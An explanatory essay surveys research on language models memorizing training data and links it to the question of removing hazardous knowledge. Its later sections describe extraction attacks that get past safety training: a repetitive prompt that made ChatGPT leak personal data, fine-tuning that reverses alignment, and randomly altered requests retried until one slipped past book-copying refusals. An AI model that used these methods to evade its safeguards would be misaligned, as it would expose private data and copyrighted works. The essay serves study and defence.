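# Memorized training data and hazardous knowledge: what privacy research found and when AI safety research used it

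## The two research fields and the argument that one missed the other's result

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, and the finished model keeps pieces of that collection. Since 2019, researchers in privacy and computer security (privacy researchers) have shown how to extract such pieces, including names, phone numbers and source code. Researchers in AI alignment and safety (safety researchers) later began to study how a model acquires knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and whether developers can remove that knowledge. Both fields were studying what stays in a model after training, which is the basis for the argument that safety researchers could have used the privacy results years before they did.

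### How a language model learns to predict text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay that explains memorization to lawyers, gives the example of "once upon a". A model whose training data include fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process with the longer sequence.

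The probabilities come from a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units in layers. Every connection between units has a strength, which the computer stores as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. The largest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI built in 2019, has about 1.5 billion of them. Nobody sets them by hand. The training procedure runs the network on a document, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights so that those tokens get a higher probability next time. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimizes for each document as

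L(θ) = −log ∏ f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ for the i-th token of the document, and f_θ for the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of the product over all tokens is a sum with one term per token. A token with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.05 adds about 3.

This formula does not distinguish learning English from memorizing a particular web page. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model would get the best possible score if it had memorized the continuation of every passage in its training data. Most researchers nevertheless expected little memorization, because the training sets were huge and developers ran through them only a few times. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text in about 12 passes, and its average loss on that text was only about 10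 percent lower than on text it had never processed. A model that had memorized its training set should have shown a much larger gap.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes how developers turn a model like this into a product. Developers first collect and clean the documents. At this stage they can also remove duplicates, private information and texts that contain dangerous knowledge, which is called data filtering. The next step is pre-training, the prediction exercise described above, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as in an exam paper.

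To turn a base model into an assistant, developers train it further. They give it examples of the behaviour they want (supervised fine-tuning), and they reward outputs that people prefer and penalize the others (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Training that teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse some requests is safety training, though many papers call it alignment. Safety training changes the base model's weights, and one dispute discussed below is how much of what the base model held survives. Developers also put filters around the model to block certain requests or answers, which doesn't change the weights.

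### Four terms

A model has memorized a piece of training data when its weights encode that piece closely enough to give it unusually high probability. Extraction means prompting a model so that it reproduces memorized training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann insist that memorization happens during training and that a copied passage in the output is a symptom of it. Researchers use several formal definitions of memorization, which differ mainly in how the model has to output the text.

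Hazardous knowledge is knowledge in a model that could help someone cause serious harm, especially with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain data or no longer has certain knowledge. A hospital might want the first, to remove one patient's record from a model, while a safety team might want the second, to make the model useless for producing a nerve agent, whichever documents it learned from. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearning research dealt mostly with privacy and removing data, and that interest in using it for safety is more recent.

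### What privacy researchers wanted to protect

Privacy researchers worried about the people whose data ended up in a training set and about the owners of confidential text. They studied several kinds of attack. Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs a rough likeness, such as a blurred face from a face-recognition system. Extraction recovers training text word for word. Before 2020, researchers had managed extraction only with small models in artificial settings, or where the attacker already knew which secret to look for.

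Carlini and colleagues extracted memorized training data from GPT-2. They had the model write 600,000 short texts and ranked these by signs of memorization, such as being easy for GPT-2 to predict but hard for an ordinary compression program to shrink. They then checked 1,800 of the top candidates by web search and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. Of these, 604 contained memorized text. Most of it was dull, such as news headlines, log files and software licences. But 32 examples held contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals, and in one case the model gave a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and street address.

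The privacy researchers were concerned with two kinds of harm. The more obvious is a breach of secrecy, as when a company trains an autocomplete tool on its users' email and the tool shows a stranger a sentence from it. The other can arise even with public data, because a phone number that someone posted as the contact for a software project may turn up in an unrelated conversation. The researchers deliberately excluded general knowledge. GPT-2 could complete a San Francisco address with a correct zip code, and they accepted this as memorization "in some abstract form", but they narrowed their definition to capture unintended memorization and concentrated on text from very few documents.

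They discussed remedies suited to those harms. One was differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the resulting model. Others were filtering sensitive documents and repeated passages out of the training data, blocking memorized text at the output, and testing finished models for leaks. Copyright owners have since also become interested in memorization. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, citing as evidence GPT-4 output that matched long stretches of its articles.

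### What safety researchers wanted to prevent

Safety researchers started from a different worry. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential agenda, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, in which a system does harm because its designers gave it the wrong objective or trained it carelessly. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which may switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for detecting no mess. They named privacy, security and deliberate abuse among the related problems they left to others, though they expected "fruitful intersection" with them.

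Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) covered a wider range of risks in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They still discussed wrong objectives, and added the possibility that a capable system might learn to behave differently when it detects monitoring. They also discussed people who would use models for cyberattacks or research on new weapons, and abilities that appear in large models without their designers' knowledge. They proposed research on ways to make a model forget a hazardous ability it has already acquired, and warned that it may be hard to tell whether the ability is gone or only hidden. They listed privacy among the related areas that they supported but set aside "for purposes of scope".

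By 2026 severe misuse had become a central concern of the field. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system) and systemic risks to society. They report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The 2025 edition of the same review covered privacy, but the 2026 edition dropped it to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

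The two fields divided the work by type of harm, and a result about what models retain went to the people who were concerned with leaks. Security research is also divided. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) group extraction with membership inference and model inversion because all three get data out of a model. They put jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training, in a separate class together with attacks on the training data, and they complain that most studies treat each threat in isolation.

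### People and laboratories in both fields

The two fields were never fully separate. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, was first author of the 2020 extraction study and second author of the 2021 safety agenda. Florian Tramèr, the study's second author, is thanked in the agenda for comments. Dawn Song of UC Berkeley worked on the study and also wrote with Dan Hendrycks, the 2021 agenda's first author, about teaching human values to AI systems. Two of the study's other authors, Tom Brown and Ariel Herbert-Voss, were at OpenAI, and Jack Clark is thanked in the study for comments on a draft. Brown, Herbert-Voss and Clark had just published the paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, with Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 agenda. The extraction study and both agendas each had authors at Google and at OpenAI.

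Carlini's account shows how someone could know the privacy result thoroughly and still not share the safety researchers' fears. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, recalls a dinner that OpenAI held in 2019 to discuss the implications of GPT-2. He went as Google's representative, to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. Looking back, he thinks he was right about GPT-2, which harmed nobody, and wrong about the models that would follow. He now takes seriously risks ranging from automated fraud to mass surveillance. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) announces his move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic to work on "safety and security". His mentor page at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists control, red-teaming, scheming and deception among his subjects (MATS, *Nicholas Carlini*).

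With this much overlap, it is hard to believe that safety researchers as a group had never heard of the extraction results. If they missed something, it was more likely how those results applied to their own problem.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for a missed connection runs as follows.

1. Models keep specific training content, and larger models keep more of it.
2. Safety training hides this content without removing it.
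3. What holds for memorized text holds for hazardous knowledge.
4. The defences that privacy researchers built were therefore a starting point for removing hazardous knowledge.
5. Safety researchers could have seen this by 2021, and acted on it only from about 2023.

The conclusion is that there was an avoidable delay. Every one of the five premises is in dispute.

The dispute over memorization is mostly about how much models memorize and whether it matters in ordinary use. OpenAI responded to the New York Times by calling the newspaper's prompts misuse and "not typical". Carlini and colleagues found 604 memorized texts in GPT-2's output, or 0.1 percent of everything they had the model write. A sceptic can call that small, but they call it an extremely loose lower bound because they inspected only 1,800 texts. They also found that the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced web addresses from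 its training data that the smallest could not.

The second premise goes further than the extraction study did. The study tested GPT-2, a base model, and suggested that later training for a specific task might make a model "forget" some of what it had memorized, but it left open how much would survive. An assistant may refuse to recite a text whether or not it still has that text memorized, so the dispute depends on experiments that try to get past the refusal.

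The argument depends heavily on its third premise, the step from text to knowledge. In its favour, both enter the weights through the same training on the same kind of documents. Against it, a phone number is a single string, and someone can check whether the model still produces it, while knowledge of how to make a toxin may come from many textbooks and articles, none of them dangerous alone. Barez and colleagues argue that a model can rebuild a hazardous ability from harmless knowledge it retains, so there may be no particular content to delete.

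The fourth premise contains the word "therefore", so it depends on the third. Its defenders can point to data filtering, since a developer who screens documents for private information can screen them for dangerous knowledge in the same pass. Critics reply that privacy tools address a different problem. Differential privacy limits the influence of a single record, while hazardous knowledge may be spread over thousands. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data, and they doubt that unlearning can control a model's wider abilities.

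The fifth premise combines a claim about foresight with a claim about dates, and the 2021 agenda can be used to argue for or against it. The agenda proposed making models forget hazardous abilities, and the leading extraction researcher was one of its authors. The idea was therefore clearly available by then, but this also gives reason to doubt that safety researchers missed it. It is also unclear what they would have worked on, since the models of 2021 contained far less dangerous knowledge than those of 2023. A delay is avoidable only if an earlier start would have produced something developers could use, and people who agree on every date can still disagree about that.

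## What counts as memorization and how it is measured

Measurements since 2018 largely support the first premise of the argument. Models keep specific training content, and larger models keep more of it than smaller models of the same family, although differences in training data can matter more than differences in size. The measured amount depends on how memorization is defined. Researchers have revised the definition several times, mainly because a good language model can predict a lot of text that was never in its training data.

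### Planted secrets and exposure

A model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. A high probability alone therefore doesn't prove memorization. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by inserting a random sequence, called a canary, into the training data. It then compared the canary's probability under the model with that of random sequences of the same form that had been left out. Nothing in English makes one of these sequences likelier than another, so a model that gives the canary a much higher probability must have learned it in training.

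In one experiment the canary was "The random number is 281265017". Nine digits allow a billion sentences of this form. The researchers ranked them all by the probability that the trained model gave them, and the canary came first. They define a canary's exposure as

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of possible canaries and rank is the canary's position in the list. With rank 1, this canary had an exposure of log₂ 10⁹, or about 30, the maximum for nine digits. A canary halfway down the list has an exposure of 1. Each further point halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model needs to find the canary.

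A canary can have maximum exposure even if the model never outputs it in ordinary use. In Carlini and colleagues' example, the canary's number begins with 2, but after "The random number is", the model gave the digit 0 the highest probability. To recover canaries, they wrote a search program that follows the most probable paths through the possible digits. It always succeeded when estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31 (the estimates can exceed the true maximum). *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuned models, still uses exposure but separately reports whether the model reproduces the secret.

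The same search program also found secrets that nobody had planted. The researchers trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, an energy company whose correspondence a US regulator had released during an investigation. Within hours, the program recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers in those emails.

In these experiments, exposure rose while the model was still improving on new text, and it peaked when that improvement stopped. Memorization therefore began before overtraining, the stage at which a model keeps getting better on its training data but gets worse on new text. Memorization also depended heavily on the amount of other training data. One small model fully memorized a number that the researchers had inserted once into 5 megabytes of financial news. In a test version of Smart Compose, Google's email autocomplete, a canary that they inserted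 10,000 times among about a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10.

### Finding memorized text in GPT-2

Exposure is of little use for a finished model like GPT-2, because it requires planting canaries before training. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues instead defined memorization for text already in the training data. A string is extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. It is k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and appears in at most k training documents. GPT-2 can reproduce the whole MIT software licence, but this is harmless because the licence appears thousands of times on the web, which makes k large. Memorizing a private phone number that appears in only one document (k = 1) could do harm.

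The researchers acknowledged that the definition makes any sentence extractable if the prompt contains that sentence and asks the model to repeat it. They avoided this problem by using only short prompts.

They generated 600,000 texts of 256 tokens each, in three batches of 200,000. For one batch, they gave GPT-2 no opening words and had it choose each token from the 40 most likely. Many of the results were near-duplicates. For another, they made the first 20 tokens much more random to vary the openings, then let the model continue normally. For the third, they started each text with 5 to 10 tokens from a web page.

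The researchers then had to pick out the memorized texts. Ranking by probability alone worked badly, because GPT-2 also gave high probabilities to repetitions of "I love you" and to the numbers from 1 to 100. They therefore ranked the texts by how much better GPT-2 predicted them than a baseline did. The baselines were the compression program zlib, two smaller versions of GPT-2, and the largest version's own prediction of the same text in lower case. Zlib also compresses repetitive text well, so such text drops down the ranking, while a random web address that GPT-2 has memorized rises to the top.

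Two more rankings used probability alone, one over the whole text and the other over its most predictable 50-token stretch, making six rankings for each of the three batches. The researchers checked 100 candidates from the top 1,000 of each ranking, 1,800 in all. About a third were memorized, but the success rate varied a lot with the method. Ranking by probability found 9 memorized texts in 100 when GPT-2 generated text without a prompt. The comparison with zlib found 67 in 100 when GPT-2 was prompted with a few words from a web page.

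Some of the memorized strings occurred in only one training document. They included the usernames of six people in a chat log and a random 87-character string that occurred ten times, all on one page. Another page listed web addresses, some of them many times, and the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every tested address that occurred at least 33 times.

Small changes to the prompt greatly changed how much memorized text GPT-2 produced. It gave the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159" and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159". Better prompts might therefore have revealed much more than the 604 memorized texts that "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" found.

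### Size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, solved the problem of finding a good prompt by taking it from the training data. They split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gave the model the prefix, and had it choose the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). The passage counted as extracted if the output matched the suffix exactly. Later papers call this discoverable extraction. For the training sentence "My phone number is 555-6789", the prefix would be "My phone number is" and the model would have to produce the number. An attacker seldom has the training data, so the test is a better measure of what a model has memorized than of the danger from a typical attack.

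They applied it to GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, and to the Pile, the public collection of 825 gigabytes that served as training data for the family. The suffix was always 50 tokens, or about 25 words. Extraction increased with three things:

- Size. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points.
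- Repetition. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile, and the rate rose steadily with the number of copies.
- Prompt length. With 50 tokens of prefix, 33 percent of the passages were extractable from the largest model, and with 450 tokens, 65 percent.

The researchers had deliberately filled this sample with repeated passages, so the percentages show trends but can't be used to estimate how much of the whole Pile was memorized. They estimated from a random sample that the largest model had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile. The comparable lower bound from the GPT-2 study was 0.00000015 percent of the training data.

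Larger models predict all text better, but this explains only a small part of their advantage on this test. Carlini and colleagues checked by giving the same prefixes to GPT-2, whose training data came from a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. Larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones.

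The researchers expected the same pattern in other model families but found it only in part. Larger models memorized more in every family, but the amounts varied widely. T5, which learns to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, had memorized 3.5 percent of passages that occurred 100 times in its data, against 53.6 percent for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. The OPT model with 66 billion weights memorized less of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and changed some of the sources, and the researchers could not tell which change reduced memorization. They did find that training without duplicates reduced memorization from 3.6 percent to 1.2 percent among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. It made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the removal procedure misses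 some near-duplicates.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that in newer models, too, memorization increases steadily with size within a family and differs widely between families. OLMo 3, the newer and more capable generation of one open family, has memorized less than OLMo 2 at the same sizes. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) suggests that size matters because training constantly makes models forget what they have already memorized, and larger models forget less. The premise that larger models memorize more therefore holds when other things are equal, which is seldom the case for models from different developers.

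### The probability of a passage

Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so a passage either passes the test or fails. Most products choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different texts. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a training passage that the greedy test misses. Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct next token was its second choice, and the output diverged from the passage there. With random sampling, the same model produced the whole suffix in 16.2 percent of attempts.

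Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of the suffix directly. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p_z = ∏ f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The notation is the same as in the training formula above, but the product runs only over the tokens of the suffix. A single pass through the model yields all the factors, so nobody has to generate any text. If one attempt succeeds with probability p_z, then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this is at least p, which means that

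n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

Suppose that a model gives every token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.95. The whole suffix then has a probability of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. For a 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once, n must be at least log(0.1) / log(0.923), which is just under 29. Small changes in the probability of each token have enormous effects:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Samples needed for a 90 percent chance |
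|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 29 |
| 0.90 | 0.0052 | 446 |
| 0.50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

At a thousand samples per second, the last row would take about 82,000 years, so in practice nobody would ever see that text by random sampling. But if each of the 50 tokens has a probability slightly above 0.5, each is also the most likely choice, and greedy decoding produces the suffix on the first attempt. Either method can therefore find text that the other misses.

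The greedy test can understate or overstate how much a user could extract, depending on how many attempts the user makes. On 10,000 Enron emails, the greedy extraction rate for Pythia 2.8B was 1.3 percent, while Hayes and colleagues reached 9.04 percent by allowing a very large number of attempts. For a user who makes only a few attempts, the greedy figure is too high. If a passage counts only when the user has at least an even chance of seeing it, the rate doesn't reach 1.3 percent until the user has made more than 17 attempts per passage.

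Requiring an exact match is also strict. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) show greedy output from one Llama model that matches *The Great Gatsby* except for an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so it fails the standard test. They found significantly more extraction when they counted near-matches like this one.

### Whole books in open models

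Researchers usually report memorization as an average over random passages. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of the sequences in their training data. Such an average can be low even when a model has memorized a few works from beginning to end.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated without permission and that several developers used for training. For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens, gave the model the first half as a prefix, and calculated the probability that it would produce the second half, the suffix. They then moved the window forward by 10 characters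 and repeated this until the end of the book. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token.

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It had memorized nearly all of *1984*, and its extractable suffixes covered about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Suffixes that the model would produce at least half the time covered 43 percent of the Harry Potter book. But only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3 were extractable from it, and it had memorized less than half a percent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author was suing Meta.

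Models memorized the most from popular books, probably because so many websites quote them. Models of similar size differed widely on the same book. Extractable text covered 49 percent of *The Alchemist* for Llama 3.1 70B, 6 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B, though the last two may not have been trained on the whole book. Meta's newer models had generally memorized more of specific books than its older models of similar size, whereas memorization decreased from OLMo 2 to OLMo 3.

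Measured memorization still depends on the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 percent with a 50-token prefix to nearly 80 percent with an 800-token prefix.

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether a whole book could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, which a test on separate passages can't show because the tester has to supply half of each window. They gave the model only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output, using a search for high-probability continuations and adding a chapter heading whenever the model ended its text. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page Harry Potter book, differing mostly in formatting. *Harry Potter* is an extreme case among the 200 books, although *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-complete copies of four books from a commercial model,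 Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### The objection that the text was merely predictable

Two papers from 2025 question whether reproducing a text proves that a model has memorized it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out that the right prompt can make a model output almost any string, and that a model can answer a sum correctly even if that sum was not in its training data. They propose measuring memorization in bits. A compression program that uses a language model can store a passage in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to the passage. Memorization is the number of bits the model saves compared with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language.

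The earlier suffix, whose 50 tokens each have a probability of 0.95, takes about 3.7 bits to store with the model's help. If the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the suffix takes 50 bits, and the difference of about 46 bits counts as memorization. If the reference model also gives each token 0.95, the difference is zero and the suffix was easy to predict.

Morris and colleagues also estimated how much a model can memorize. They trained small models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes, while the Llama 3 model of that size was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. This is an extrapolation, since their largest model had 1.5 billion weights, but the gap is too wide for a moderate error to close. A model can therefore keep only a small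 part of its training text word for word, which fits the uneven results for books.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and collected 50-token passages that it could complete. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of the deleted passages. When they also removed text that partly overlapped with the deleted passages, the figure fell to about 1 percent.

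Most of the 40 percent had near-copies elsewhere in the training data or were simple patterns such as counting. The experiment makes it harder to prove from a model's output that a particular document was in the training data. It also shows that deleting the exact copies of a text may not stop a model from learning it. It is weak evidence against memorization in general, and Liu and colleagues themselves report that the passages a model can complete mostly come from its training data.

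### Comparison with text the model never saw

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, reply to both papers with a control group. They run the same test on passages from the training data and on comparable passages from after the end of training, which the model cannot have memorized. The later passages show how high a probability can get through predictability alone. For a training passage s and N control passages, they calculate

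p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls with a score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

and count s as memorized only if p̂(s) is no higher than a false-positive rate they have chosen in advance, such as 0.1 percent. The idea resembles the ranking of canaries in 2018, with real passages in place of random numbers. It also closes the gap in the definition from the GPT-2 study. A model that can repeat any sentence on request will repeat the control passages too, so no training passage stands out.

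They tested the method on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, using passages from Wikipedia. They took 5,000 training passages from entries dated between 2021 and the end of 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it completed 7.54 percent of the training passages, with a false-positive rate of 1.84 percent. Predictability alone would therefore account for about 24 percent of the apparent extractions. Studies that count such short matches without controls overstate memorization.

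With 50 tokens, the model completed fewer training passages (0.74 percent), but the false-positive rate was only 0.04 percent. All of the false positives came from a single control passage, which turned out to overlap with the training data. When the researchers used probabilities instead of greedy decoding and set the false-positive rate at about 0.1 percent, they could attribute 2.64 percent of the 50-token passages to memorization, but only 1.06 percent of the 10-token ones. These results largely answer the objection for passages of the length most studies use.

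The test's reliability depends on how closely the controls match the training passages. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a test on his stories has to use a looser comparison. For four books, Cooper and colleagues found a closer match in a newer book by the same author. They removed quotations of older works from the newer book and used the highest probability in the remaining text as the threshold. With only one control book in each pair, they can't state an error rate. Still, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so the 0.1 percent limit in the 2025 study of books was very cautious. By the new thresholds, the model has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

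Much of this text would never appear in practice. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and that a model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts. If that number is 100,000, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. The model has memorized more than five times as much of the novel, and for most of that text, a failed extraction would be no evidence that it is missing from the weights.

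## What a model keeps after it is trained not to reveal it

Most of the measurements above come from base models or from models whose weights anyone can download. The second premise is that safety training, a later stage, hides memorized content without removing it. Content is hidden if the weights still encode it but the model is very unlikely to produce it in normal use, and removed if the weights no longer encode it. Ordinary tests don't show which has happened, because the passage fails to appear in either case. But if someone later gets the model to produce a long passage without supplying it, safety training had only hidden it.

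### The extraction study of ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, November 2023) was the first large test of this kind on a commercial assistant. Nasr and colleagues began by automating a step from the GPT-2 study, in which people had to check every possible match by hand. They had nine models with public training data write a billion tokens each, starting from short snippets of Wikipedia, and a program looked up every run of 50 tokens in the training data. Copied runs made up between 0.16 and 1.44 percent of the output. Each model reproduced at least 365,000 different 50-token sequences, and one reproduced 2.9 million. The prompts were much like those in the GPT-2 study, so the older method had been recovering far more training data than anyone could verify.

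OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers compared its output with nine terabytes of text from four public collections that other developers use for training. They counted output as memorized if it shared a run of at least 50 tokens with this text. They had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens in recent news articles, and they doubled that figure to be safe. The method misses training text that is absent from the four collections. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found that 150 were memorized, while the automatic comparison had found 70.

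GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model the researchers tested, at first appeared to have memorized almost nothing. In 50 million tokens of its responses to ordinary requests, only 0.02 percent were part of a passage copied from training data. The figure was 0.85 percent for a sibling model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. The researchers then found that a certain kind of repetitive request made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and write like a base model. It then copied training data at about 150 times the normal rate. For about $200 in usage fees, they extracted more than 10,000 different memorized examples. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9 percent contained memorized personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers.

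"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" estimates that an attacker could extract about a gigabyte by spending more on queries. This estimate is much less certain than the count of 10,000 examples already extracted, because it assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new memorized text at roughly the rate of a smaller open model.

The study's most useful experiment for the second premise applied the standard prefix-and-suffix test to the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced. The model completed only 3.5 percent exactly, so the test missed over 90 percent of the passages that ChatGPT had already written out in full. The sibling model, which was fine-tuned differently, completed 75 percent. Because both models had memorized the same passages, Nasr and colleagues concluded that the text came from pre-training and had survived later training. They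 suggest that models forget slowly and that fine-tuning is too short, compared with pre-training, to erase much.

The experiment can't show how much safety training erased. All 1,000 passages came from ChatGPT's own output, so they couldn't include any that safety training had erased.

### Exploits, vulnerabilities and base models

The researchers noticed the odd behaviour on July 11, 2023, and took almost three weeks to realize that the output contained training data. Others saw the behaviour in early August but did not recognize the training data. The team told OpenAI on August 30 and published after the customary 90-day wait.

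The researchers published their results with advice based on a distinction from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular way of attacking it. OpenAI could stop this exploit by training the model to refuse such requests or by filtering them out, but ChatGPT would still have memorized a lot of its training data and could still stop behaving like an assistant. Someone else might use those weaknesses in a completely different attack, so the researchers warned against assuming that a patch for the exploit also fixes the vulnerability.

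They also advised developers to test base models as well as finished products. Even the best memorization tests of the time would have missed almost everything ChatGPT had memorized, because safety training suppressed the behaviour they were designed to detect. But the researchers acknowledged that a base model trained on the whole internet can write hate speech, and that nobody would take this as proof that the assistant built on it is defective. They therefore recommended testing the base model, the model after safety training, and the complete system with its filters. Together, these tests show what safety training has to suppress and whether the finished product suppresses it.

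This advice applied well beyond privacy. Nasr and colleagues used memorization as one example of a harmful ability that stays hidden from people who don't know how to prompt for it. They compared their attack with other work in which hostile prompts had made aligned models produce harmful text. They concluded that safety training was promising but could not fully resolve "security, privacy, and misuse risks in the worst case". Most of the ten authors were at Google DeepMind, and some of the ten had been measuring memorization for years. Privacy researchers had therefore published the second premise as a general lesson about safety testing by November 2023, although their evidence was about copied text.

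### Commercial models in 2025

A peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), followed at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It describes two attacks that undo safety training and reports thousands of recovered examples. One of the attacks uses fine-tuning. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) recounts that Javier Rando trained ChatGPT further through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and that the altered model reproduced pieces of New York Times articles. These came from OpenAI's earlier training, not from Rando's data. The attack illustrates the earlier warning because a filter against repetitive requests would not stop it.

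Whole books followed. *Extracting books from production language models*, whose four near-complete copies from Claude 3.7 Sonnet came up earlier, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the opening words of a book, asked for the continuation, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers had to try many randomly altered versions of the first request until one got past the refusal. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

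| Model | Share of the book extracted | Altered requests before success | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

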